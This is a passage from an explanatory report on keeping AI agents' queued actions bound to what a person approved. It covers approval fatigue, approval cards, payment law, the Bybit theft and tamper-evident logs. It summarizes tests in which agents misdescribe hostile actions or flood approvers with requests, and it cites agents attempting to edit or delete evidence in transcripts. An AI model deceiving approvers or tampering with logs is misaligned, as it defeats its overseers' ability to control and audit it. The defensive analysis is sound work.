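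These mistakes come from comparing strings, which programs do without error. Alzomai and colleagues concluded that software should do the comparison. They proposed that the customer photograph the computer screen with a phone, which would read the text and compare it with the bank's message. In their trial with 12 people, the phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. A deferred action needs no photograph, because the system already holds both sets of values as data. The re-check can find the changed digit, so the manager can spend her time checking whether the supplier has really moved banks.

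None of these studies involved a wait of several days. The bank customers confirmed a payment they had just entered, whereas the finance manager would have to remember Tuesday's invoice or open it again.

### Habituation and approval rates

People tend to pay less attention to a request the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for this effect in the records of 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Habituation could explain this, but the agents' code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which agents to trust. The study compared the shift across agents to test whether better code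 explained it. Still, records of this kind can't show which explanation is right, because nobody controlled which code each reviewer saw.

Approval rates for agents' permission prompts are much higher. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such prompts, cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of them. A perfectly careful user would also approve 93 percent if that share of the requests were acceptable, so the rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

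A more informative measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent's task required. They approved 40.3 percent of these actions (96 of 238) with ordinary prompts and 46.1 percent in a more automated condition. In a third condition, where a policy written by each participant determined which actions led to a prompt, participants approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached them.

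This is a reason for caution about reducing the number of prompts. In the study's initial randomized sample of 94 people, self-written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than ordinary prompts did, though the policy group had only 16 participants and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. The 66.8 percent figure is harder to interpret because people may have chosen prompts for actions they were already inclined to allow. Selective re-confirmation after a failed re-check differs from these policies because it depends on a measured difference rather than the manager's guess about what will matter. However, the manager shouldn't be the one who decides which differences to ignore.

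People also turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt gave the user too little information, such as a script's name but not what it would do. Because the reports are about problems, they don't show how often prompts work.

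Better information helps approvers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several displays using requests that could each look permissible alone but complete a forbidden sequence of actions. Each display was tested with 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests.

| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% |
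| A chronological log with the relevant facts | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them added a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7, so this further gain may not be real. For a deferred action, the relevant facts are those that have changed since the first approval. Even with the best display, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

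### Displays generated from the payload

A re-confirmation screen is no use if the agent can write what it displays. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, ASU, therefore generates the approval screen, which they call a card, from the stored payload. The card's title names every recipient or account, including those in a blind-copy field. The card marks text and numbers as different types, makes invisible characters visible, and flags a first-time recipient. Argument names that the agent chose appear in a separate section so that they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

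Kodathala and colleagues also examined the sample approval card in the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's design for purchases by agents. The card shows a name that the merchant chose, but the signed approval refers to the merchant's identifier. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the person approving.

The tests of the card used language models and simulations as approvers, not people, so the results don't show how often a finance manager would notice a change.

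#### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a model answer permission requests in place of a person. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 recent models from nine vendors in this role, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model received the user's original request and one proposed action, and had to approve or refuse. The action was presented in three forms: the agent's description alone, the card with the agent's explanation, and the card without it. Each model judged every case four times in each form, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

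The models refused 30 percent of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98 percent when shown the card with the explanation. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, caught only 52 percent from the description but all of them from the card, because a more capable model still can't find a fact that the description leaves out. In one case, the agent emailed the right report to the user's boss but also blind-copied a stranger, which its description didn't mention. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

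The card also led to more false refusals. The rate at which the models refused harmless requests was 0 with the description and 0.16 with the card and explanation. Most of these refusals resulted from the test's design. To avoid using real messages, the researchers had filled the message bodies with markers such as "report placeholder", which the card displayed and the description did not. The models cited the marker in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 0.02. The marker can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

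The models did worst on plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits exchanged or a look-alike email domain. They caught 88% of these from the card. That is far better than bank customers did with single digits, though the tests are too different to compare directly. A digest comparison would catch all such changes if they happened after approval, so a model should not replace it. A model could be more useful for judging whether a detected difference makes sense, but it would need Tuesday's original request, which the system would have to save with the approval record.

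Removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to the models. It changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of them.

#### Simulated approvers

For their other tests, Kodathala and colleagues wrote programs that imitate different kinds of approver. One compares every field with what the user's task requires, better than any person could. Another checks the prominent fields and misses certain changes at assumed rates, such as 20 percent for a change in the first part of an email address. Others accept whatever the agent says, approve 30 percent of requests without reading them, or become less careful with each prompt. The researchers chose all these rates themselves, so the results show what follows from those assumptions.

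In one test, which used 609 combinations of user tasks and hostile instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent described the user's intended action while requesting a hostile one. Against the approver that compares every field, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% when it saw the card. That 3% consisted of actions that ASU's policy allowed without asking. The card did not help the approver that believes the agent, because the card still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the attack's success rate against this approver from 54% to 5%. The results with language models suggest that this weakness may not apply to every approver, but nobody has tested this card on people.

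Showing only part of the payload also let more attacks through. Many banks ask customers to confirm just the amount and the payee. With that display, the approver that looks at prominent fields let through 20% of the attacks, compared with 6% with the full card, even when the agent described its actions truthfully. An amount and a payee describe most of a bank transfer but very little of an email or a database deletion. For example, the display left out an email's subject, text and extra recipients.

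The separate phone brought no measured benefit in either the scripted attacks or the AgentDojo comparisons, and neither set of tests compromised the screen of the agent's own computer. It is unknown whether people check more carefully on a second device, and the Berlin card reader is a reason not to assume they do.

The simulations also covered an agent that sends many requests until somebody approves one. Without ASU's limits on the number and rate of requests, an attack using up to 30 requests per session always succeeded against the approver that reads prominent fields. The limits lowered the success rate to between 0.45 and 0.60. However, they could cause delays in a queue of deferred actions. ASU allows only three pending approvals per user, so if a faulty migration altered 300 queued transfers, most would have to wait for review. It would be better for the system to identify the common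 cause and ask someone to examine the migration.

Another simulation varied how often the system asked an approver who became less careful with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 0.62 of sessions when the system never asked and 0.35 when it asked about everything. Asking only about amounts and new payees gave 0.31, but 0.25 of that came from actions that no longer led to a prompt, so selective asking helps only if it covers the actions that matter. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

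### An illustration with 1,000 queued actions

The same trade-off applies to re-confirmation. Suppose a company queues 1,000 approved actions and considers two policies. Under one, it has no re-check and asks the manager to approve every action again from a full display. Under the other, it runs a re-check and asks only when that fails, with the difference highlighted. All the numbers below are assumptions:

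- 20 actions have undergone a harmful change. This is probably far too many for a real company, but it keeps the results in whole numbers.
- 60 others have a harmless difference that the re-check reports.
- The re-check detects 15 of the 20 harmful changes. The other five concern facts that its designer left out.
- The manager catches 40 percent of harmful changes when she has to find them herself, close to the bank customers' rate for a single digit.
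- She catches 80 percent when the system highlights them. This is a guess, because none of the experiments above tested it.
- She wrongly refuses 2 percent of sound actions under the first policy. Under the second, she refuses 5 percent of those with a harmless difference.
- She spends one minute on each ordinary request and four on each highlighted difference.

| Expected result | Ask about every action | Ask after a failed re-check |
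|---|---|---|
| Requests to the manager | 1,000 | 75 |
| Harmful changes stopped | 8 | 12 |
| Harmful changes that run | 12 | 8 |
| Sound actions refused | About 20 | 3 |
| Manager's time | 16 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours |

The selective policy does better here, but that depends on the re-check. Let *r* be the share of harmful changes that the re-check detects, *s* the share of highlighted changes that the manager catches, and *u* the share that she catches without help. Selective re-confirmation stops more harmful changes when

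*rs* > *u*.

With *s* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.4, the re-check has to detect more than half of the harmful changes to do better than having the manager look at everything. If it detected only 8 of the 20, she would stop 6.4 on average, rather than 8.

The company could also run the re-check, highlight what it finds, and still ask about all 1,000 actions. If the manager stayed as alert as before, she would stop 14 harmful changes: 12 of the 15 highlighted ones and 2 of the other 5. But if hundreds of uneventful requests reduced the share of highlighted harmful changes she stops from 80 to 60 percent, she would stop only 11 in total. The value of asking about everything therefore depends on how quickly repeated requests make her less attentive, which the company can estimate only roughly from the review records.

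A material-difference rule would save more of her time. If the designer could safely exclude 50 of the 60 harmless differences, she would receive 25 requests and spend an hour and 40 minutes on them. But a mistake in the rule would let a harmful change run without a request.

Eight harmful changes run under the selective policy. The re-check missed five of them, and only choosing better facts to compare would stop those. It detected the other three, but the manager approved them. For a changed account number, the company could require more than her approval, such as a call to the supplier on a telephone number it had before the change.

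## Evidence from payment rules and cases

Banks had to deal with payments being changed after approval long before companies used AI agents. A customer would approve one transfer, and malicious software on the customer's computer would send the bank a different one. European law now requires banks to tie an approval to the payment the customer agreed to.

### Codes tied to amount and payee

EU payment law often requires *strong customer authentication*, in which customers prove who they are in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. This check produces an authentication code, which the customer may type in or a banking app may send automatically. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* sets out what that code must do.

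Article 5's central requirement is *dynamic linking*. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from alteration while the customer authenticates. Under Article 4, the bank can accept each code only once.

These rules address payload changes, display mismatches and approval reuse, but they bind far fewer details than the digest of the supplier transfer does. Article 5 names only the amount and the payee, so someone could change the invoice number, the paying account or the run time without invalidating the code, unless the bank linked those too. Leaving out the run time can be convenient because the transfer can then move from Friday to Monday without a new code. But neither article sets an expiry time, so the code alone wouldn't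 prevent the transfer from running a month late.

Article 5 also doesn't specify when the bank has to compare the payment with the code. If the manager schedules the transfer with her bank on Tuesday, the bank can check the code then and hold the order until Friday. The duty to protect the amount and payee applies "throughout all of the phases of the authentication", which presumably end on Tuesday. The article doesn't expressly require another comparison on Friday.

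If the transfer waits in the company's own queue instead, the bank receives nothing until Friday, when the manager may not be there to produce a code. Article 17 lets banks skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that the systems are at least as secure. Many automated company payments could therefore run without a dynamically linked code, and the company's own binding would have to tie each approval to the amount and payee.

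Other exemptions let customers give a form of permission in advance. A customer can authenticate once to put a payee on a trusted list, or to start a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and the bank may then accept later payments without a new code. Banks can also exempt remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the payments since the last authentication either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five.

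### What a batch approval leaves free

Companies often send many payments in one file. For such a batch, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code had to be specific to every account number, since a file might contain thousands. In its published answer, *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) confirmed that it did. Changing, adding or deleting a single account number invalidates the code.

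The individual amounts are a different matter. Suppose a batch pays 18,400 euros to supplier A, 5,000 to B and 2,600 to C. If someone swaps the amounts for A and C, the total is still 26,000 euros and the payees are the same, so the code can remain valid even though C receives 15,800 euros too much. In general, for *n* payees with amounts *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the rule fixes only the sum

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ = *A*,

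which leaves *n* − 1 of the amounts free to vary. An attacker would need to control one of the listed accounts to profit, but a faulty sorting job could mix up the amounts with no attacker involved. A digest of the whole file would detect either change.

The display rule for batches is also looser. According to EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer should be able to check the list of payees "should the payer wish to do so". A manager can therefore approve a batch after reading only the total.

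A strict link also has a drawback. If one supplier in a batch of 3,000 changes banks before the manager's code has been used, correcting the supplier's account number requires her to approve the whole batch again, as with the shared digest in the TYPO3 extension.

### Revoking and checking scheduled payments

Under the EU's current Payment Services Directive, PSD2, a customer can revoke a future-dated payment until the end of the business day before the agreed date. The manager could therefore cancel Friday's transfer until the end of Thursday, after which she would need the bank's agreement. This deadline applies only if the bank already holds the order. If the transfer is still in the company's own queue, the company can stop it until the executor sends it, but once the bank has received an order for immediate payment, the customer can't normally revoke it.

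According to a question published by the EBA (2026), a customer who sets up a standing order consents to several future payments, each a separate transaction. According to the same question, if the customer sets up the order through a *payment initiation service*, a company that places orders at the customer's bank, that service typically receives no information about whether the later payments ran. An agent platform in the same position would know what the customer approved but not what the bank executed, so it couldn't compare the two.

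The planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR) keeps the revocation deadline and dynamic linking. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position in October 2026, the European Parliament's economic committee then approved it, and the full Parliament was provisionally due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

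The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), which contains the text agreed in April, also includes a requirement close to re-confirmation. If the bank has objective reasons to suspect fraud, beyond the payment being unusual, it must suspend the payment and try to contact the payer, explaining the risk it has found. If the payer doesn't answer in time, the bank decides whether to pay based on the information it has, so unanswered requests have no fixed default of failing open or failing closed.

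#### When the name check happens

European banks also compare the payee's name with the account number, a service called *verification of payee*. Euro-area banks have had to offer this for euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and those elsewhere in the EU must do so by 9 July 2027. The PSR will extend the check to all credit transfers, probably from mid-2029, 27 months after the regulation enters into force.

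The check comes before the customer authorizes the payment. Bird & Bird's *DG FISMA provides clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation* summarizes European Commission guidance that places it after the customer has entered the amount, name and account number, and before the order counts as received. If the manager schedules a transfer with the bank on Tuesday, the bank therefore checks the name that day, and the rules don't appear to require another check on Friday. If the company's executor instead sends a new order on Friday, the bank can check the name then, but the executor needs instructions for what to do if the name doesn't match.

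This makes the company's own queue better than the bank's in one respect, because the check happens closer to execution. But companies can opt out of the check for bulk payments, according to LUXHUB, a Luxembourg open-banking company. Those that do would have to compare the account numbers with their own records. The check also can't detect a changed amount, or a fraudster's account whose name matches the one in the order.

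### Permission within limits in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies similar ideas to purchases by AI agents. It centers on the *mandate*, a signed statement of what the user has authorized. If the user is present, she can approve the exact purchase, including the merchant and the price. If the agent will buy something later, she can sign an *open mandate*, which sets limits such as the allowed payees, the currency and a budget. The agent then chooses a purchase within those limits.

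With exact approval, a verifier accepts a purchase only if it matches the signed one. With an open mandate, it has to check each limit. Suppose the mandate allows payees in a set *M*, one currency, and a total budget *B*. The verifier should accept payment number *k* only if its payee is in *M*, its currency matches, and

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₖ ≤ *B*.

The user's signature protects the limits, as it would protect a digest. The merchant or a company that processes the payment then has to check the agent's proposed purchase against the limits. The agent can't be relied on to do this check, since a compromised agent could falsely report that its purchase was within the limits.

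#### The case for bounded permission

Exact approval is appealing for the supplier transfer because the invoice already states the amount. But many deferred payments have details that nobody knows in advance, such as next month's electricity bill or the price of a flight the agent should buy if the fare drops. For these payments, exact approval would either be impossible or fail at the first change, and the manager would have to approve again.

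Limits can also protect her without relying on her attention. Suppose she approves one payment to the supplier's stored account number, for no more than 18,500 euros, between Friday and the following Wednesday. The executor can then correct the invoice number or move the payment past a bank holiday without a new approval. It would still reject a different account number or an amount of 81,400 euros, and it could overpay the supplier by at most 100 euros.

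The possible loss from a payload change depends on which values the permission fixes. Fixing the account number and leaving the amount slightly open limits the loss, but if the permission fixes the amount and lets the agent choose any payee, all 18,400 euros could be lost. Exact approval is safer where the details are already known and a mistake would be costly, while bounded permission is better where small changes are normal and the designer can limit the harm they cause.

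EU law is moving in a similar direction. The agreed PSR text includes an exemption for recurring transfers of varying amounts if the payer's agreement with the payee sets out the frequency and the circumstances in which amounts can change. The payer must use strong authentication when agreeing to the arrangement. The Council of the EU's text also delays remote increases to a customer's spending limit by four hours, unless the customer has adjusted the delay or opted out of it. A company could similarly delay increases to an agent's permissions, so that somebody who gained access to the manager's account couldn't raise a limit and use it immediately.

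#### What the tests of AP2 found

Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference implementation, and its limits withstood every attack on binding that they ran. The software matched payees by the merchant's identifier, so a misleading name couldn't redirect a payment. An agent couldn't change a payee or currency that the user had fixed. The software stored each amount in a single whole-number field, so an attacker couldn't add a second, negative amount to make the total look small.

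The weaknesses were in the parts around the signed mandate. The sample approval card shows the merchant's chosen name instead of the signed identifier, sets no maximum length for the name, and doesn't reveal invisible characters. Under AP2's specification, developers should display mandates on a trusted surface, but copying the sample would still reproduce these flaws.

The other weakness is that AP2 enforces a cumulative budget only if the developer saves a record of earlier payments and supplies it at each check. Without that record, the software accepted two payments that were each within the budget but together exceeded it. With a budget of 20,000 euros, for example, an agent could pay 18,400 euros twice and spend 36,800. If the verifier always starts with an empty record, *k* payments can total up to *k* times the budget.

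Kodathala and colleagues leave both problems to developers, since neither breaks the signed mandate. That is fair, but a budget is one of the main reasons to trust an open mandate, and a signature can't show how much of it has been spent. The spending record therefore needs the same protection against simultaneous use and restored backups as a record of used approvals. If several merchants can charge the same budget, each sees only its own sales, so one party that sees every payment has to keep the total.

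These tests covered the reference code with placeholder data. They don't show how often companies make either mistake in their products, or whether users choose sensible limits.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. The signers prepared and viewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

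Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft for Bybit, found that somebody had altered code on Safe's website. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet, which let the thieves empty it. Safe said the attackers had gained access through a developer's compromised computer.

This was a display mismatch. Binding the approval to the payload could not have detected it, because the signatures were valid for exactly what the wallet executed. Re-checking the payload would also have found no difference, because the harmful version was already there when people signed. Requiring several signatures gave less protection than it seemed to, since all the signers depended on the same website.

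An independent program could have detected the mismatch by decoding the transaction and comparing it with the transfer Bybit intended. It could have shown the signers that the transaction would change the wallet's controlling program, or refused anything other than an ordinary transfer. It would have had to get the transaction from the signing device or the raw data, because a summary from Safe's website could have been false too.

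An altered page would also defeat ASU's guarantee about what a person saw. A separate phone helps only if it gets its display from a source the attacker can't alter. Bybit's transaction didn't wait in an agent's queue, but a waiting period could have given an independent program time to inspect the signed transaction before it ran.

### Payments to changed supplier accounts

Fraud involving supplier details is more common and usually needs much less technical skill. In *business email compromise*, criminals use a hacked or imitated email account to request a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about this type of fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion. These totals include other false payment requests as well as changed supplier accounts, and they exclude unreported losses.

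The town of Arlington, Massachusetts, described one such case in 2024. Criminals posing as a contractor on a school building project persuaded the town to switch from paper checks to electronic transfers. The town then sent four payments, totaling about $446,000, to an account the criminals controlled.

Which checks would work depends on when the change happens. Suppose the accounts department replaces a supplier's account number on Monday because of a false email, and the manager approves the transfer on Tuesday. The payload, the display and the supplier's record all contain the same wrong number, and none of them changes before Friday, so comparing Tuesday's versions with Friday's would reveal nothing. Comparing the number with the one used in the last successful payment to that supplier could reveal the change, but only if the company keeps the earlier number where the accounts system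 can't overwrite it.

If the false change comes on Wednesday, a transfer that stores the old account number still pays the right supplier, but one that only refers to the supplier's record needs to be checked again.

| Check | Bybit's display mismatch | Supplier's account changed before approval | Supplier's account changed during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest or signature | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the payload only refers to the supplier's record |
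| Re-check against values at approval | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Independent display of the payload | Can reveal it | Shows the new account, which may look correct | Can reveal it if repeated after the change |
| Bank's check of name and account number | Does not apply | Can detect it if the names differ | Can detect it if the bank checks after the change |
| Call to the supplier on an old, known number | Does not apply | Can detect it | Can detect it if made after the change |

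A telephone call is the simplest check and probably the best one for a new account number, because it doesn't depend on the records or emails the criminal has altered. It is too slow for every payment, but suppliers change banks rarely enough that a company can require a call each time.

PYMNTS, a payments news site, warns that an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments combines powers that companies normally divide among several people. It reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account. This would stop the agent from changing the payment after approval. It wouldn't help if the agent had already put the wrong account number in the supplier's record, so the power to edit supplier records has to be separate too.

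### Who bears the loss

Who bears the loss from a wrong payment can depend on who caused it and what the approval covered. Under the agreed PSR text, a payment isn't authorized if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. According to the law firm Linklaters, this makes the payment provider liable. The provider must generally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

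That rule would seem to help a company whose transfer an outsider altered after approval. It is less clear how the rule would apply if the company's own agent made the change with credentials the company had given it. If the change happened in the company's queue, the bank would also have received a valid-looking order from its real customer.

When a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank bears the burden of proof. Under the Council of the EU's text, a record of successful authentication alone isn't necessarily enough to prove authorization. A company's signed approval of a different payload would be useful evidence, though it wouldn't show who made the change. PSD2 currently lets banks and business customers agree to different rules on proof and revocation, so the company also has to check its contract.

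Money is harder to recover when a supplier's account number has been changed. The agreed text treats a payment as correctly executed if it went to the account number in the order, even if that number was wrong. The customer's bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If a failure to apply the name check properly caused the loss, the bank or payment service responsible may have to pay compensation. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes the PSR's new refund for impersonation fraud as a right for consumers deceived by someone posing as their payment provider, so it wouldn't help a company's accounts department deceived by someone posing as a supplier.

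US law gives the customer less protection when an agent exceeds its authority. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a consumer who gives an agent account credentials is presumed to have authorized its electronic transfers, even ones the consumer didn't intend. For business payments and wire transfers, the customer generally has to accept even an unauthorized payment if the bank followed in good faith a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. A US company in the same position as the one in the supplier example would therefore often bear the loss.

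Credit card purchases are easier to dispute. A consumer can challenge a purchase that was not delivered as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Visa also requires companies that provide agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep transaction records. Even if these rules are followed, the user can still sue the company that runs the agent.

The dispute between a user and the agent's provider is the least settled. The analysis on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck her bags. The booking satisfies every stated limit, but she may say that she obviously wanted a usable ticket. An open mandate can prove the limits she signed but not the ones she took for granted. The outcome would depend on what she asked for, what the agent understood and what records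 survive.

### No public case of an altered queued action

There appears to be no public case of a confirmed loss caused by someone altering an AI agent's queued action between approval and execution, although researchers have demonstrated such changes in released agent software, as the audits showed. The Bybit theft involved no AI agent, and a supplier's account number can change without anyone altering a queued action.

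The absence of a known case is weak evidence that these systems are safe. Deferred actions by agents are still fairly new, and there is no public count of how many run each day. A company that doesn't compare an action with what was approved when it executes may never notice an alteration. If the company does notice a wrong payment, it may blame the agent or record the payment as ordinary supplier fraud, especially if its approval record doesn't contain the exact payload. It may also have no duty to publish what happened.

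A simple calculation shows how much could stay hidden. Suppose companies notice 20 percent of harmful alterations, correctly identify half of those, and publish 20 percent of the cases they identify. These numbers are assumptions, but together they would make only 2 percent of alterations public. If 50 had occurred independently, the chance of seeing no public case would be

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If 50 harmful alterations occurred, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none became public. The absence of public reports would be more reassuring if companies routinely compared the actions they approved with those they executed and published the results.

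## Logs that connect approval to execution

A company can compare the actions it approved with those it executed only if its systems record both. Agent frameworks leave much of this to the developer, since none in the October 2026 audit kept an approval record that an outsider could verify. The company has to decide which events to log, how to match them, and how to detect tampering with the log.

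### Events to record

Eight kinds of entry cover the life of a deferred action. For the supplier transfer, they are:

| Event | Usual writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Agent's host computer | The proposed payload and its digest |
| Display | Program that draws the approval screen | A copy or digest of what the finance manager saw |
| Approval | Approval service | Her name, her decision, the payload digest and the expiry time |
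| Queue entry | Scheduler | The digest of the stored payload and the run time |
| Edit | Program that made the change | Who made it, and the digests before and after |
| Re-check | Executor | The values compared and the result |
| Dispatch | Executor | The digest of what it sent, and the attempt number |
| Receipt | Bank | The amount, the account and the bank's reference |

Every entry also needs a time and an identifier for the action. The bank's receipt is the only entry from outside the company, so it is the best evidence that money moved. The executor should put the action identifier in the payment reference so that the company doesn't have to match bank receipts to actions by amount and date.

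Schrock's draft has an optional field for the display entry. The approver's device signs a digest of the displayed content together with the payload digest. An investigator can later regenerate the display from the payload and compare its digest with the signed one, which would reveal many display mismatches. Schrock notes that a match doesn't prove that the content reached the physical screen.

Edits are harder to record. A program that changes the queue through the scheduler can write a log entry, but an administrator who edits the database directly may leave none. The company therefore can't rely on edit entries alone to find changes, and also has to recompute the digest from the queue's current contents.

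### Matching the records

*Reconciliation* means matching approval, queue and execution records to find actions that differ or have no match. A program can do it in five steps:

1. Collect all entries with the same action identifier, including those on the bank's statement.
2. Find the latest valid approval and compare its digest with the queued payload or, after the run, with the dispatch entry.
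3. Compare the bank's amount and account number with the approved payload, since the bank doesn't compute the company's digest.
4. Count the dispatches and receipts for each approval, and report duplicates.
5. Report any expected entry that is missing, and any that reached the log long after the event.

The program has to check each approval against the bank's statement to find approved transfers that never ran. It also has to check each payment on the statement against the approvals to find payments that nobody approved, including any that the agent made without going through the queue.

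Suppose the log for the supplier transfer has six lines, with digests shortened to four characters.

| Line | Time | Event | Writer | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday 10:02 | Proposal | Agent's host computer | 4c1e |
| 2 | Tuesday 10:15 | Approval by the finance manager | Approval service | 4c1e |
| 3 | Tuesday 10:16 | Queue entry for Friday at nine | Scheduler | 4c1e |
| 4 | Wednesday 16:40 | Clerk corrects the invoice number | Accounting system | 4c1e becomes b7d0 |
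| 5 | Friday 09:00 | Dispatch | Executor | b7d0 |
| 6 | Friday 09:01 | Receipt for 18,400 euros | Bank | None |

The manager approved 4c1e and the executor sent b7d0, so the program reports a mismatch. Line 4 records the clerk's change to the payload, and no later line records an approval of b7d0. The bank's receipt has the approved amount and account number, so the supplier received the correct payment. An ordinary bookkeeping check of the bank's statement against the invoices might have found nothing wrong.

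The program also reports that the display and re-check entries are missing. The executor probably skipped the re-check, because comparing the digests at nine would have stopped the transfer. If line 4 were missing too, the program would still find the mismatch between lines 2 and 5, but nobody could tell from the log who made the change or when.

### Reconciling before the run time

If the company runs this comparison on Wednesday night, it finds b7d0 in the queue and 4c1e in the approval record. The scheduler can then hold the transfer, and the manager has all of Thursday to approve the correction. If the company waits until Friday afternoon, it finds the same mismatch after the money has been sent. If the edit had changed the account number, the company could only ask its bank to try to recover the payment. After a wrong deletion, it could restore the customer records from a backup.

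Suppose the last nightly comparison finishes at two on Friday morning, seven hours before the transfer. The transfer waits about 71 hours in total, so if an edit is equally likely at any time, the chance that it falls in the gap is

7 / 71 ≈ 0.10.

Someone who knew the schedule and wanted to avoid detection would wait until after two to make a change. The executor's check at nine covers changes made between two and nine. Reconciliation covers cases where the executor's check is broken or missing, as in the six-line log, as long as reconciliation runs as a separate program.

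Reconciliation after the run is still necessary. Only the bank's records can show that it paid twice, or that it never paid at all.

### Hash chains

Someone who can change the queue may also be able to change the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete evidence in transcripts.

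A *tamper-evident log* is one in which later alterations or deletions can be detected. The simplest kind is a *hash chain*, where each entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it. If *e*ᵢ is the content of line *i*, the log stores

*c*ᵢ = SHA-256(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ),

starting from a fixed value *c*₀. Suppose somebody changes the digest in line 2. A verifier who recomputes *c*₂ gets a value that differs from the stored one. If somebody removes line 4 instead, the numbering has a gap, and *c*₅ no longer follows from the line before it.

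But the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can remove line 4, renumber the rest and recalculate every later hash in well under a second. The new chain is as consistent as the old one. Cutting entries from the end requires no recalculation, since lines 1 to 3 already form a valid chain.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), tackled this for a computer that an intruder might take over. The computer and a separate trusted machine start with the same secret key, *A*₀. For each entry, the computer makes a keyed hash of the current chain value, then replaces the key with

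*A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ)

and erases the old one. (The actual formula adds a fixed label to the key before hashing.) Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an intruder who arrives on Thursday finds only Thursday's key and can't forge a replacement for Wednesday's entry. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log.

This also helps reveal when the end of the log has been cut off. The intruder can delete Wednesday's and Thursday's entries but can't produce a valid closing entry for the shortened log, so the trusted machine detects the deletion when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey note that after the takeover, the intruder can write any entries they like, and no cryptographic method can stop them from deleting old ones. They also say that if the two machines have a reliable, secure connection, the computer should send each entry to the trusted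 machine as it is created. Most accounts departments have such a connection, so that is probably the better choice for the transfer.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, a verifier may have to process everything logged since. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records:

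1. Hash each record separately to get A, B, D and F.
2. Hash A with B to get C, and D with F to get G.
3. Hash C with G to get H, the *root*.

Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root, H. To show that record 3 is in the tree, the log's operator supplies only F and C. The verifier hashes record 3 to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result is H, the record is in the tree. The number of hashes needed grows logarithmically with the number of records.

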